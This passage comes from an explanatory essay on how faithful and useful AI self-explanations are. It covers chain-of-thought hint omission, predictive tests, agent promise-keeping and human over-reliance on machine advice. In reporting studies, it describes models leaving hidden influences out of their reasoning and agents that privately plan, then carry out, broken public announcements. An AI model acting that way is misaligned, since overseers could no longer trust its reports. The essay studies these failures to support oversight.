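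Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports much lower figures from tests of 11 models in December 2025. GPT-5.2 mentioned hints 2.0% of the time, Grok 4 21.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 43.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48.5%. But Mehta counted every question that contained a hint, even if the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. A model that wasn't influenced by a hint can leave it out and still explain its answer faithfully, so these figures are a weaker measure of faithfulness than Young's.

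Mehta also asked the models in a follow-up question whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this to mean that they had noticed the hint when they first answered and left it out of their explanations. But the original question was still part of the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it after the follow-up. In another test, Mehta told models at the start to look for hints and report them. They reported every real hint, but also reported hints in 68.2% of the questions that had none.

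Rates like Young's and Anthropic's affect how much Ana can learn when a chain of thought doesn't mention something. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben's note changed the model's recommendation, and the chain of thought doesn't mention the note. Suppose also that the chain of thought never mentions the note when it made no difference. If real influences are mentioned 70% of the time, the chance that the note changed the recommendation falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50), or 23%. If they are mentioned only 25% of the time, the chance is still 43%, so she learns very little from the omission.

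### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that leaving out a hint doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. Any explanation in words has to compress a very complicated process, so it may describe part of that process correctly and omit the rest.

They support this with three kinds of evidence from small language models. First, they tested whether chains of thought that had failed the hint test still affected the answer in other ways, for example by replacing the whole chain with three dots. In many cases the answer changed, so it had depended on the chain. Second, they found that part of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the chain of thought even when the chain never mentioned the hint. Third, they had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, one model had an almost 90% chance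 of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, although the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference with two less conversational types of hint.

The third result is weaker than it sounds. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of independent attempts would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Ana usually sees only one explanation, which would omit the hint 87% of the time.

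But Zaman and Srivastava are right to separate the two failures. If the hot bearing and Ben's note both affected the model's recommendation, and the model mentions only the bearing, its explanation is true but incomplete. Ben's explanations are often incomplete too. The omission matters to Ana if knowing the missing part would change her expectations. If the model would have left pump 7 running without the note, she will wrongly expect it to stop other pumps with hot bearings, even if what it wrote about pump 7 is true.

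### Predicting the next answer

We can test those expectations directly. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging an explanation by whether it lets people predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, we expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Ana does something very similar when she uses Ben's explanation to assess his belief system.

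In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslims and pork isn't commonly eaten. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it said no. Across a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions of how GPT-4 and an earlier model would answer, based on their explanations, were right about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more plausible didn't lead to better predictions.

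An observer might make good predictions without any explanation, so later studies measure how much the explanation adds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of people and situations and asked for a judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted what each model would say about a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

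(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the result would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained useful information about how it would decide other cases.

Some explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. This happened about 15% of the time with the smallest model and 6% to 9% with the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

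The predictors in this study were language models, and the same kind of explanation may help people less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct predictions out of 700. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. GPT-4 is an old model, and people may also have become more confident because they were seeing the questions again. Even so, the explanations seem to have made people think they understood GPT-4 much better than they actually did.

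The participants' comments suggest why the benefit was so small. Explanations helped when they gave a definite criterion that also applied to the altered question. They didn't help when the alteration involved something the explanation hadn't covered, and a persuasive detail sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction. Hong and Roth saw no clear advantage for chains of thought, which the model writes before its answer, and Chen and colleagues found that they did not do substantially better than reasons written afterwards.

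Better writing doesn't seem to help either. The company could, for example, have a language model turn LIME's list into smooth prose. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested something similar by rewriting the most important piece of evidence behind an answer as more fluent text. This only very slightly improved how well another model could predict the answers to altered questions. If the prose adds no information, Ana shouldn't trust it more than the list.

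### Do models know their own reasons?

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could. They asked other models that had given the same answer to explain it. Predictors did better with the model's own explanation than with an outsider's, even when the outsider was a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The people choosing homes to rent seemed to have such knowledge too.

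But a model could pass this test without any insight into how it reached its answer. Suppose it tends to treat chest pain as a sign of heart disease. Its explanations will then tend to mention chest pain, whether or not chest pain decided the case, and it will draw on the same tendency when it judges the next patient. An outside model has different tendencies, so its explanation is a worse guide to what the first model will do. In the same way, Ana can learn something about Ben's beliefs about pumps from his rationalisations, even when they misdescribe why he stopped one.

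This would be enough for some of Ana's purposes, since she mainly wants to know what the model will do next. It also fits *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which argues that models' explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, because a model can produce a coherent but misleading account by going along with the user or making things up.

Models have some knowledge about themselves. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Training can give them more self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether a particular change to a question would change their behaviour. The models became substantially better at this, even on kinds of question they hadn't been trained on. The results were weaker and more mixed when the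 researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is the skill Ana needs.

Another approach is to look inside the model and put what we find into words. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that do this. One answers questions about a model's internal activity, another describes the activity in sentences, and the third breaks it down into labelled features. None of them helped a second model predict how the first would respond to altered questions. The second tool's sentences usually mentioned both the altered detail and the behaviour, but they stated that the detail caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did. These tools have helped researchers find behaviours deliberately trained into a model, but so far they don't seem to be much help in explaining ordinary behaviour.

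### Is there a belief system to assess?

When Ana assesses Ben, she assumes that his beliefs stay roughly the same from day to day and however she words a question. If he said that bearings seize above 90 degrees when she asked about "the bearing", but above 60 when she asked about "that bearing", she could not use either answer to predict what he would do next.

A language model's output sometimes depends on small differences in wording. Karvonen and colleagues asked a model to explain a short piece of code that picks a random number. It misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two of its inputs "max" and "min", although they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which didn't change how the code worked, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into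 a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted", it wrote a comedy.

*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model asked the same question twice can give different answers with different explanations. One explanation may therefore describe only one of several ways the model might have responded.

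But Karvonen and colleagues were looking for surprising behaviour, so their examples don't show how common such shifts are. Some of Young's figures are more reassuring. When he moved a wrong answer to the top of the list, models switched to it in only about 3% of runs. When he falsely told them they had previously chosen a particular wrong answer, they switched to it in about 11%. Models followed the hints more often overall, in 20% to 45% of runs depending on the model, but changing an answer can be reasonable when a professor disagrees with it.

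By Dennett's predictive standard, the models in Mayne and colleagues' study had something like beliefs about heart disease, because their stated reasons helped to predict their other judgements. But we can't assume these beliefs form a connected system like Ben's. A model may follow a rule across many patients and then abandon it after a change in wording that Ben wouldn't notice. Ana would have to find out when the model follows each rule before relying on it.

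### What Ana learns from the program

Suppose Ben and the language model both tell Ana that the bearing is at 95 degrees and that these bearings seize above 90. She can check the temperature with her thermometer and the limit in the manual. If both are correct, she has a good reason to stop pump 7, whether it came from Ben or the model.

The explanations also help her predict what each of them will do next. She can be fairly confident that Ben knows the rule and will recognise it tomorrow in different words. The rule the model gave is a useful guess about how it will handle similar cases, though there is some risk that it will mislead her. It is more useful if the model stated a definite temperature than if it wrote a fluent paragraph about bearing wear. Either explanation may leave out something that affected the decision, but she has a better idea of what Ben might have left out.

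LIME's list would show her less about rules but more about which readings affected the monitoring program's output on pumps very like pump 7, including the opened casing, which no engineer would have mentioned. It wouldn't show her how those readings work together, or what the program would do with a very different pump.

Ana can, however, test a machine's explanation straight away. She can give the language model the same log with the bearing at 85 degrees, then with Ben's note deleted, and then with the same facts in different words, and see whether its recommendation changes as its explanation implies. This test would work less well on Ben, because he would remember his first answer.

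## Can a machine be held to the reasons it gives?

Suppose the language model at the waterworks accurately explains why it recommends stopping pump 7: the bearing is at 95 degrees, and these bearings seize above 90. A week later it recommends stopping pump 3, whose bearing is at 70 degrees, and gives no new reason. If Ben did this, Ana could point out the inconsistency, and he would have to defend the decision or change it. It isn't obvious that she can hold the model to its reasons in the same way, or that it made sense to ask it for reasons at all.

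### Is it a mistake to ask?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that asking an automated system for its reasons is a mistake. She is writing about decision subjects, such as people refused a mortgage by a system. They may want to know whether the system treated them fairly, or what they could change before applying again. For this they need a *difference maker*, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. This could be, for example, the lack of a long-term loan history.

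But an applicant may then wonder why loan history matters. It might show how responsibly someone uses credit, or only correlate with being well off, arguably a less fair basis for refusing a loan. Taylor concludes that people sometimes need the reason behind a decision, meaning what motivated and justified using that factor. She doubts that an automated system has any such reason to give. When we ask for somebody's reasons, we treat them as a rational being like ourselves, and an automated system lacks the rationality and sentience that usually make this appropriate. She compares asking a system for its reasons to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on your car, or asking a cloud why it rained on you.

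Whether the comparison holds depends on what Ana wants to do with the answer. If she only has to decide about pump 7, she can check the reason herself, and it doesn't matter whether it came from a rational being or from something that isn't one, such as the manual.

She may also want to predict the next recommendation, and an explanation may help. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues studied helped to predict models' other judgements, whereas a cloud gives us no explanation to help forecast the next shower.

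Even an explanation of why a factor matters need not involve anyone's reasons. The monitoring program treats a recently opened casing as a sign of trouble, perhaps because engineers mostly open pumps that are already failing. Nobody chose this rule, but Ana can still judge whether it is a good one, and she can ignore it just after a routine service.

Taylor's argument is more convincing about criticism. When Ana tells Ben he is being inconsistent, she assumes he can see the conflict and has some motive to resolve it. We can't assume this about a tree, and may not be able to about a program. So Ana can sensibly ask a machine for reasons she can check, but it is less clear that she can hold the machine to them.

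### Explanations that don't bind the program

People who have stated a reason tend to bring their later decisions into line with it, as the research on mindshaping suggests. Peters contrasts them with an opaque program that relies on a second program, such as LIME, to explain its decisions. The second program can't change how the first one works, so a wrong explanation will stay wrong until an engineer notices.

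His example is a program that, like COMPAS, predicts whether people will reoffend. The second program might report that someone's age led to a high risk score when the first had used ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the data. The explanation would then fail for people who don't fit that correlation. A human decision-maker who made the same mistake about her own reasons could try to go by age from then on, which would make her explanation more accurate over time. But if she didn't know that ethnicity had influenced her, she might not remove its influence.

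Peters worries that explanations from machines will mislead people who don't realise that this self-regulation is missing. When a doctor says she is prescribing flu medication because the patient is sneezing and has a headache, the patient accepts this partly because he assumes she will live up to her stated reasons. If a program gives the same explanation, he will probably assume the same of it. Peters thinks we should tell people that the explanation has no effect on the program, but he accepts that they might then reject good advice from accurate programs. He infers the patient's assumption from the way we criticise inconsistent people, and cites no experiment testing whether people assume the same of machines.

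Developers have a reason not to let the explanation control the program. If the program had to follow LIME's short list, it would lose any accuracy that its complexity had added. But this is a problem only if the explanation dictates every decision. The waterworks could instead flag each recommendation that conflicts with an earlier explanation and have Ana review it. Peters compares a single person with a single automated system, and sets aside combinations of people and machines like this one.

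### Language models that keep notes

A language model both writes the explanation and makes the next decision. Developers now use language models to build *agents*, which write text and also take actions, such as operating other software. Some agents keep notes or written plans from one session to the next. If an agent has written "stop these pumps above 90 degrees" in its notes, that sentence can affect what it does about pump 3. A stated reason can therefore influence later decisions, which it could not do in Peters's explanation programs.

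Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that written reasoning can steer what an agent does. Their agents moved around simple grids described in text. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision and made the agent act on it, its action followed the inserted reasoning. But they also found that information about the situation, and about which actions were worth taking, was often present in the agents more reliably than it showed in their behaviour. So we can't assume an agent will follow a rule just because the rule is in its notes.

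The agent also needs somewhere to keep the rule. *Speech act theory*, the study of what people do by saying things, treats a promise as defective if the speaker can't do what was promised. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this idea to agents, whose abilities depend on how somebody set them up. If the model at the waterworks has no memory between sessions and writes "I'll use the same limit from now on", its promise is defective. Ana can find out by checking whether it saved anything.

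If the agent does have the rule, we can ask whether it acts as it said it would. Agents are very consistent when they act immediately. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actions. The two seemed to differ in 26.4% of cases for the model Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, but most of these mismatches were errors by the software that read the agents' reasoning. For example, if an agent wrote that it could call a bet but that raising was stronger, the software might record the decision as a call. When the agents labeled their decisions, the mismatches fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

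*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine leading models in six games in which groups of 3 to 10 players announced their moves to each other before making them. According to its subtitle, the models "easily break public promises for self-interest". But the players met only once, so they had no future cooperation to lose by breaking a promise.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play ten-round games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When agents broke their announcements, they had usually written in their private plans that they would, and in the conditions with the most deception they had done so more than 90% of the time. Most broken announcements were therefore not slips or changes of mind. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in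 another.

If this also holds outside games, Ana can't test how reliably a model does what it says it will do in one kind of task and assume the result applies to others. She should also ask to see its private plan. But players in these games could gain by misleading each other, and a model that only advises on pumps may have no such incentive.

Agents may also misunderstand what they have committed to. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes selected exchanges between agents that could apologise to each other and then choose again whether to cooperate. In one, GPT-5.5 wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust, and both agents then cooperated. In another, Claude proposed mutual cooperation, then defected while its partner cooperated. Claude also once described a round as cooperation when both agents had chosen the option that counted as defection. A few selected exchanges can't show how common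 this behaviour is, but the last one shows that an agent can fail to cooperate without planning to cheat.

All these studies test whether a model keeps to its reasons in new cases, which is what Ana wants to know, and the evidence is mixed. The models in Mayne and colleagues' study judged short, structured descriptions, while Karvonen and colleagues looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended requests. The ordinary explanations of the two models Karvonen's team tested didn't help other models predict what those two would do. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations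 helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but that there was much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. A stated reason may therefore be a fair guide to how a model will handle routine pump readings, but a poor one when the model does something strange, which is when Ana most wants an explanation.

These prediction studies also don't test whether giving an explanation changes what a model does later, only whether the explanation describes how the model already tends to decide. To test this, researchers could have an agent explain a decision about one pump and then judge new pumps, with the explanation saved in its notes for half of them and deleted for the rest. If the agent followed its stated rule more closely when it had the note, Peters's argument would no longer fully apply to such agents.

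Even then, the agent would be following the rule because the rule was in its notes, whereas Ben follows his partly because he would be embarrassed if Ana caught him breaking it. If Ana complains to the agent, it may apologise and correct itself, but the complaint will have no effect next week unless something saves it. If the rule is wrong, though, she can edit the note, which she can't do with Ben.

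### Can scientists trust an opaque system as they trust a colleague?

Scientists already depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, as Hardwig pointed out. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI systems don't fit this arrangement. She starts from the view that science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for what they do. Even with instruments, a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it, because they understand it.

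Nobody fully understands some AI systems. Koskinen calls them "essentially" opaque, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, because people cannot know everything relevant to how they reach their results. One of her examples is a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that makes image classifiers identify almost any scene as a toaster, for reasons that aren't entirely clear. Instruments also have value judgements built into them, such as which kinds of error to risk. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the judgements in an opaque system. Scientists end up depending on it as they would on a colleague, although it can't take responsibility for anything.

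Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that we often take responsibility for things we don't fully understand. Parents don't know everything that goes on in a three-year-old's brain, but they are responsible for the damage he does. If responsibility required full understanding, scientists couldn't answer for their own conclusions, because they don't fully understand their own minds. Peters thinks it is enough if developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Where the system doesn't regulate itself, developers can do so by constraining it and checking its explanations against earlier findings.

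The example of the child supports less than Peters needs. His parents may have to pay for a broken window, but that gives nobody a reason to believe what he says. Koskinen makes a similar distinction in her reply, which *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) quotes at length. She accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for opaque tools, but denies that they can take informed responsibility for the tools' results. That would require someone who could explain on request how the system classified its data. She thinks scientists can meet this kind of demand because they can publish whatever others need to evaluate a conclusion.

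Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She supports her diagnosis by pointing to plaques on the scan and citing her training and past accuracy. Peters argues that explanation programs can provide the same kinds of support by highlighting the features a system used and reporting how its developers trained it and how accurate it is. Developers can also hide a highlighted feature to see whether the system does worse. Some uncertainty will remain, but Peters suggests that trust comes in degrees, so research that uses opaque systems might deserve somewhat less trust than research done by people alone.

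Peters is right that we can't demand full understanding. But the plaques differ from the radiologist's training and record because another doctor can look at the plaques and judge whether they support the diagnosis. The radiologist's training and record would be reasons to rely on her even if she had pointed to nothing. If a program finds a pattern in 300 sensor readings and no engineer has a name for it, highlighting the readings gives Ana nothing to judge. Koskinen's objection still applies to such cases, but it is much weaker when people can check a result for themselves.

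Other philosophers question whether trust is needed at all. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to the claim that scientists can rely on an opaque system only if they trust someone who understands it. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends the philosopher Baron's view that enough good evidence from past cases can justify trusting a system that nobody can explain. If trust includes holding someone answerable, such evidence justifies relying on the system but not trusting it. Koskinen and Peters don't disagree about this, since Peters defends trust in the developers.

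### What the people in charge have to explain

Perhaps, then, Ana should ask the company for reasons, not the program. Taylor considers a similar idea, that an automated system has reasons "by proxy" because its decisions reflect the reasons of the company that uses it. She objects that companies often keep those reasons to themselves. She adds that a general right to such explanations would expose institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. She would rather judge automated systems by their results. But secrecy is easier to deal with than essential opacity, because the waterworks can refuse to buy a program from a company that won't answer its questions.

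The company would have to explain something different from what Ben explains. He explains why he wants to stop pump 7. The company has to explain why anyone should use its program to make such decisions. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters says that developers should make sure of five things:

1. The system is accurate.
2. Experts in AI have tested and validated it.
3. Its developers designed it, and update it, together with scientists in the field where people will use it.
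4. Someone monitors and constrains it so that it stays reliable.
5. Its explanations are understandable, plausible, consistent, and faithful and complete enough for the purpose.

At the waterworks, meeting the third condition might mean that pump engineers had told the developers why people open casings. The fourth would require the company to say who checks the program after each update and what happens when a sensor fails. Peters leaves open how faithful an explanation must be, because that depends on what is at stake.

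The company should also be able to say why the program's rules are good ones. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people subject to institutions they can't easily leave have a right to both a causal explanation of how the rules led to a decision and a normative explanation of what justifies those rules. She thinks people need both to look after their own interests. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases there is no such right. Even if that's correct, Ana could use both kinds of explanation in her work. She needs to know that an opened casing raises the program's estimate of the risk, and why the company thinks it should. The second question is like the mortgage applicant's question about loan history, but Ana is asking someone who can have reasons.

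The company can also make commitments, which the program may not be able to do. Suppose it tells the waterworks that the program will never recommend a shutdown for temperature alone if the bearing is below 90 degrees. It can test every update against that rule before release. If the program breaks the rule anyway, Ana can complain to the company, which might lose a customer. So the company, like Ben, has a motive to be consistent, and it can change the program to match what it said. But it can make such commitments only about behaviour it knows how to test or block.

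Responsibility becomes harder to assign when several companies are involved. Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, and that the resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. They conclude that anyone who combines models from different companies needs to test how the models interact. If the waterworks connects one company's monitoring agent to another company's scheduling agent, each company may have tested only its own. The waterworks chose to connect the agents, so it is responsible for how they work together.

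The waterworks might try to pass this responsibility on to Ana, since she approves the shutdowns. That would be fair if she could have checked the bearing herself, but not if the recommendation came from a pattern in 300 readings and she had no access to the test results and no authority to overrule the program.

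## Do machine explanations help people know when to rely on a machine?

If Ana makes the final decision on shutdowns, she needs to follow the program when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. This is called *appropriate reliance*. The company says its "Why?" button will help her do this. Greater trust among engineers who have the button wouldn't be enough to show that it does, because they may also trust the program more when it is wrong.

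Many studies measure only trust. For example, *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 750 people who had watched a simulated chatbot diagnose an illness. The type of explanation made no clear difference to trust when the illness was migraine, which most people already knew about. But the survey couldn't show whether anyone would have caught a wrong diagnosis.

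### Counting right and wrong advice separately

To measure reliance, researchers can proceed as follows.

1. A person answers a question alone.
2. The person sees the machine's advice, with or without an explanation.
3. The person gives a final answer.
4. The researchers take the cases where the advice differed from the first answer, and count separately how often the person adopted right advice and how often the person rejected wrong advice.

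Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, credit this two-part measure to Schemmer and colleagues. Some experiments skip the first step and count only how often final answers match right and wrong advice. That is simpler, but it doesn't distinguish people who took the advice from people who would have given the same answer anyway.

Suppose Ana judges 100 pumps. She and the program are both right about 50 and both wrong about 10. They disagree about the other 40, and each is right about 20 of those.

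| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she adopts (out of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Wrong advice she rejects (out of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Right final answers (out of 100) | 76 | 74 |
| Her trust in the program (out of 7) | 4.1 | 5.3 |

With explanations, she follows the program in 28 of the 40 disagreements instead of 18. The explanations lead her to accept four more right recommendations and six more wrong ones, so she trusts the program more but becomes less accurate.

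Suppose a better program is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, and she adopts right advice and rejects wrong advice at the same rates as before. Explanations would raise her score from 75 to 78. Someone who counted only her right answers would conclude that the explanations had helped her judge the advice, although she still catches fewer of the program's errors when she sees explanations. She could score 80 by following every recommendation without reading any explanations.

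### What the experiments found

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's advice whether or not it was right. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made the advice easier to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that findings on explanations and reliance conflict.

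Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People given both a machine's advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people given the advice alone, so nearly all the benefit came from the advice.

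Even 0.09 may be too high. In studies with a low risk of bias, the benefit was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. Haag found no clear difference between lists of influential factors, similar examples, and descriptions of what would have changed the machine's output. The analysis covers these older kinds of explanation, not the reasons language models write for their own answers. It also measures only accuracy, so a small average could hide large changes that cancel out, as some of Ana's do.

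Three recent experiments reported results for right and wrong advice separately and used explanations in ordinary language. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

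In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people with a high school education judged a model's answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers chose problems that people could follow but could rarely solve, so that participants would have to depend on the explanations. Mishra and colleagues gave 240 people advice that was right 75% of the time and had them judge whether used cars were fairly priced.

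| Experiment | What people saw with the advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| | Explanation defending the answer | 74% | 58% |
| | Model's chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| | Summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% |
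| | Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 70% | 60% |
| | Explanation | 75% | 62% |

Explanations consistently led people to accept more right advice. They helped people reject wrong advice much less, and explanations that gave only reasons for the answer never helped them do so. Kim's participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones even without explanations, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

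In all three experiments, explanations raised acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice, so people may have learned something from them. But Mishra and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two increases. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, but their figures don't support this, since acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. However, with 25 people in each group, each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points mean little.

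Some results are more favourable. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that people without medical training interpreted radiology reports more accurately when the machine's advice came with an explanation. Such findings don't necessarily conflict with the less favourable ones, because anything that makes people follow the advice more will improve their answers if the advice is usually right.

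People can also rely on a machine too little. In Mishra's experiment, participants overruled right advice about twice as often as wrong advice. They made the right decision 62% of the time with the plainest display and 67% of the time with the most detailed one. If they had always agreed with the machine, they would have been right 75% of the time.

### Comparing the machine's reasons with our own

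Kim's participants rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses included explanations, those with right answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and those with wrong answers 5.51. The researchers had obtained the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and the explanations for wrong answers seemed as good as those for right ones to people who didn't know the answer.

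Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, suggest how people read such explanations. They propose that we start by assuming a machine will see things as we do, and then compare its explanation with the ones we would give ourselves. They apply this to a task in which people guess whether a program will classify a picture as, say, a toaster or a quill. A map shows which parts of the picture mattered to the program. In their model,

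P(output | explanation, case) ∝ P(output | case) × p(explanation | output, case)

The first term on the right is what the person expects before seeing the explanation. The second term increases as the explanation becomes more similar to the one the person would give for that output. It equals λe^(−λ(1 − similarity)), where λ sets how quickly the term shrinks as similarity falls.

Suppose Ana can see which readings the program has highlighted for pump 7, but not yet what it recommends. The pump looks fine, so she initially puts the chance that the program will recommend a shutdown at 20%. The program has highlighted the bearing temperature. On a scale from 0 to 1, this highlight has a similarity of 0.9 to the explanation she would give for a shutdown and 0.2 to the one she would give for leaving the pump on. If λ is 3, the odds of a shutdown recommendation rise by a factor of e^(3 × (0.9 −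 0.2)), or about 8, and her estimate rises to 67%.

If the program highlights the opened casing instead, she may learn nothing, because she wouldn't have cited the casing for either recommendation. The explanation could be faithful and still be useless for this purpose.

The theory is about how people guess what a machine will do, but the same habit of comparing the machine's reasons with their own would also help explain why wrong answers convince them. A language model learns from human writing, so it can often give the reasons a person would give, whether or not the conclusion is true. If Ana judges those reasons by how closely they match her own, she will be most easily misled when she and the model are both wrong.

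Explanations might be more useful when they show how a machine's reasoning differs from a human's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which explanations that did this improved people's decisions about when to delegate to a machine. It also describes a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in a machine's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

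People may not prefer the explanation format that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, presented reasoning in six formats to 50 people, with errors planted in some of it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning was better for finding the errors. With their preferred formats, participants flagged more correct reasoning as wrong, and often reported high trust but little willingness to check.

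### The promise of an explanation

The presence of a "Why?" button could make Ana feel she understands the program, even if she never presses it. Ostinelli and colleagues attribute this illusion to a feeling of empowerment and report that it can lead people to rely on an algorithm without good reason. The effect depends partly on whether people think the explanation would help them use the algorithm better.

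Links to sources may work in a similar way. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Yet when Theta gave a right answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7. Some participants wrote that having sources made an answer more credible. The links in the experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but a model can also invent sources, and people who never click on them wouldn't notice.

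### When checking is quicker than doing the task

An explanation is most likely to help if it lets Ana check the advice faster than she could work out the answer herself. Lim and colleagues base this point on earlier work. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people verify only when it takes little enough effort.

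Suppose a full inspection of pump 7 takes an hour, and following a wrong recommendation wastes three hours of work. If the program is wrong a quarter of the time, an inspection that always reveals the mistake saves 45 minutes on average, which is less than the hour it takes. But if the explanation is that the bearing is at 95 degrees, Ana can measure the bearing in two minutes. Even if this reveals only half of the program's mistakes, it saves about 22 minutes on average, so she should do it. If the explanation is that the program found a pattern in 300 readings, she has no quicker check and must still choose between following the advice and inspecting the pump.

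This could explain why the explanations in Mishra's experiment helped so little. They described how the system had assessed the car, but gave participants no new evidence about the car.

Sometimes people can check an explanation by reading it. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. It then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The comparison is rough because only three questions had inconsistent explanations, but it suggests that some people read the reasons and can use them to catch a mistake.

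### Confidence, track records and sources

The company could put something other than an explanation next to each recommendation. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the methods for reducing over-reliance into two main groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the system and how reliable it is.

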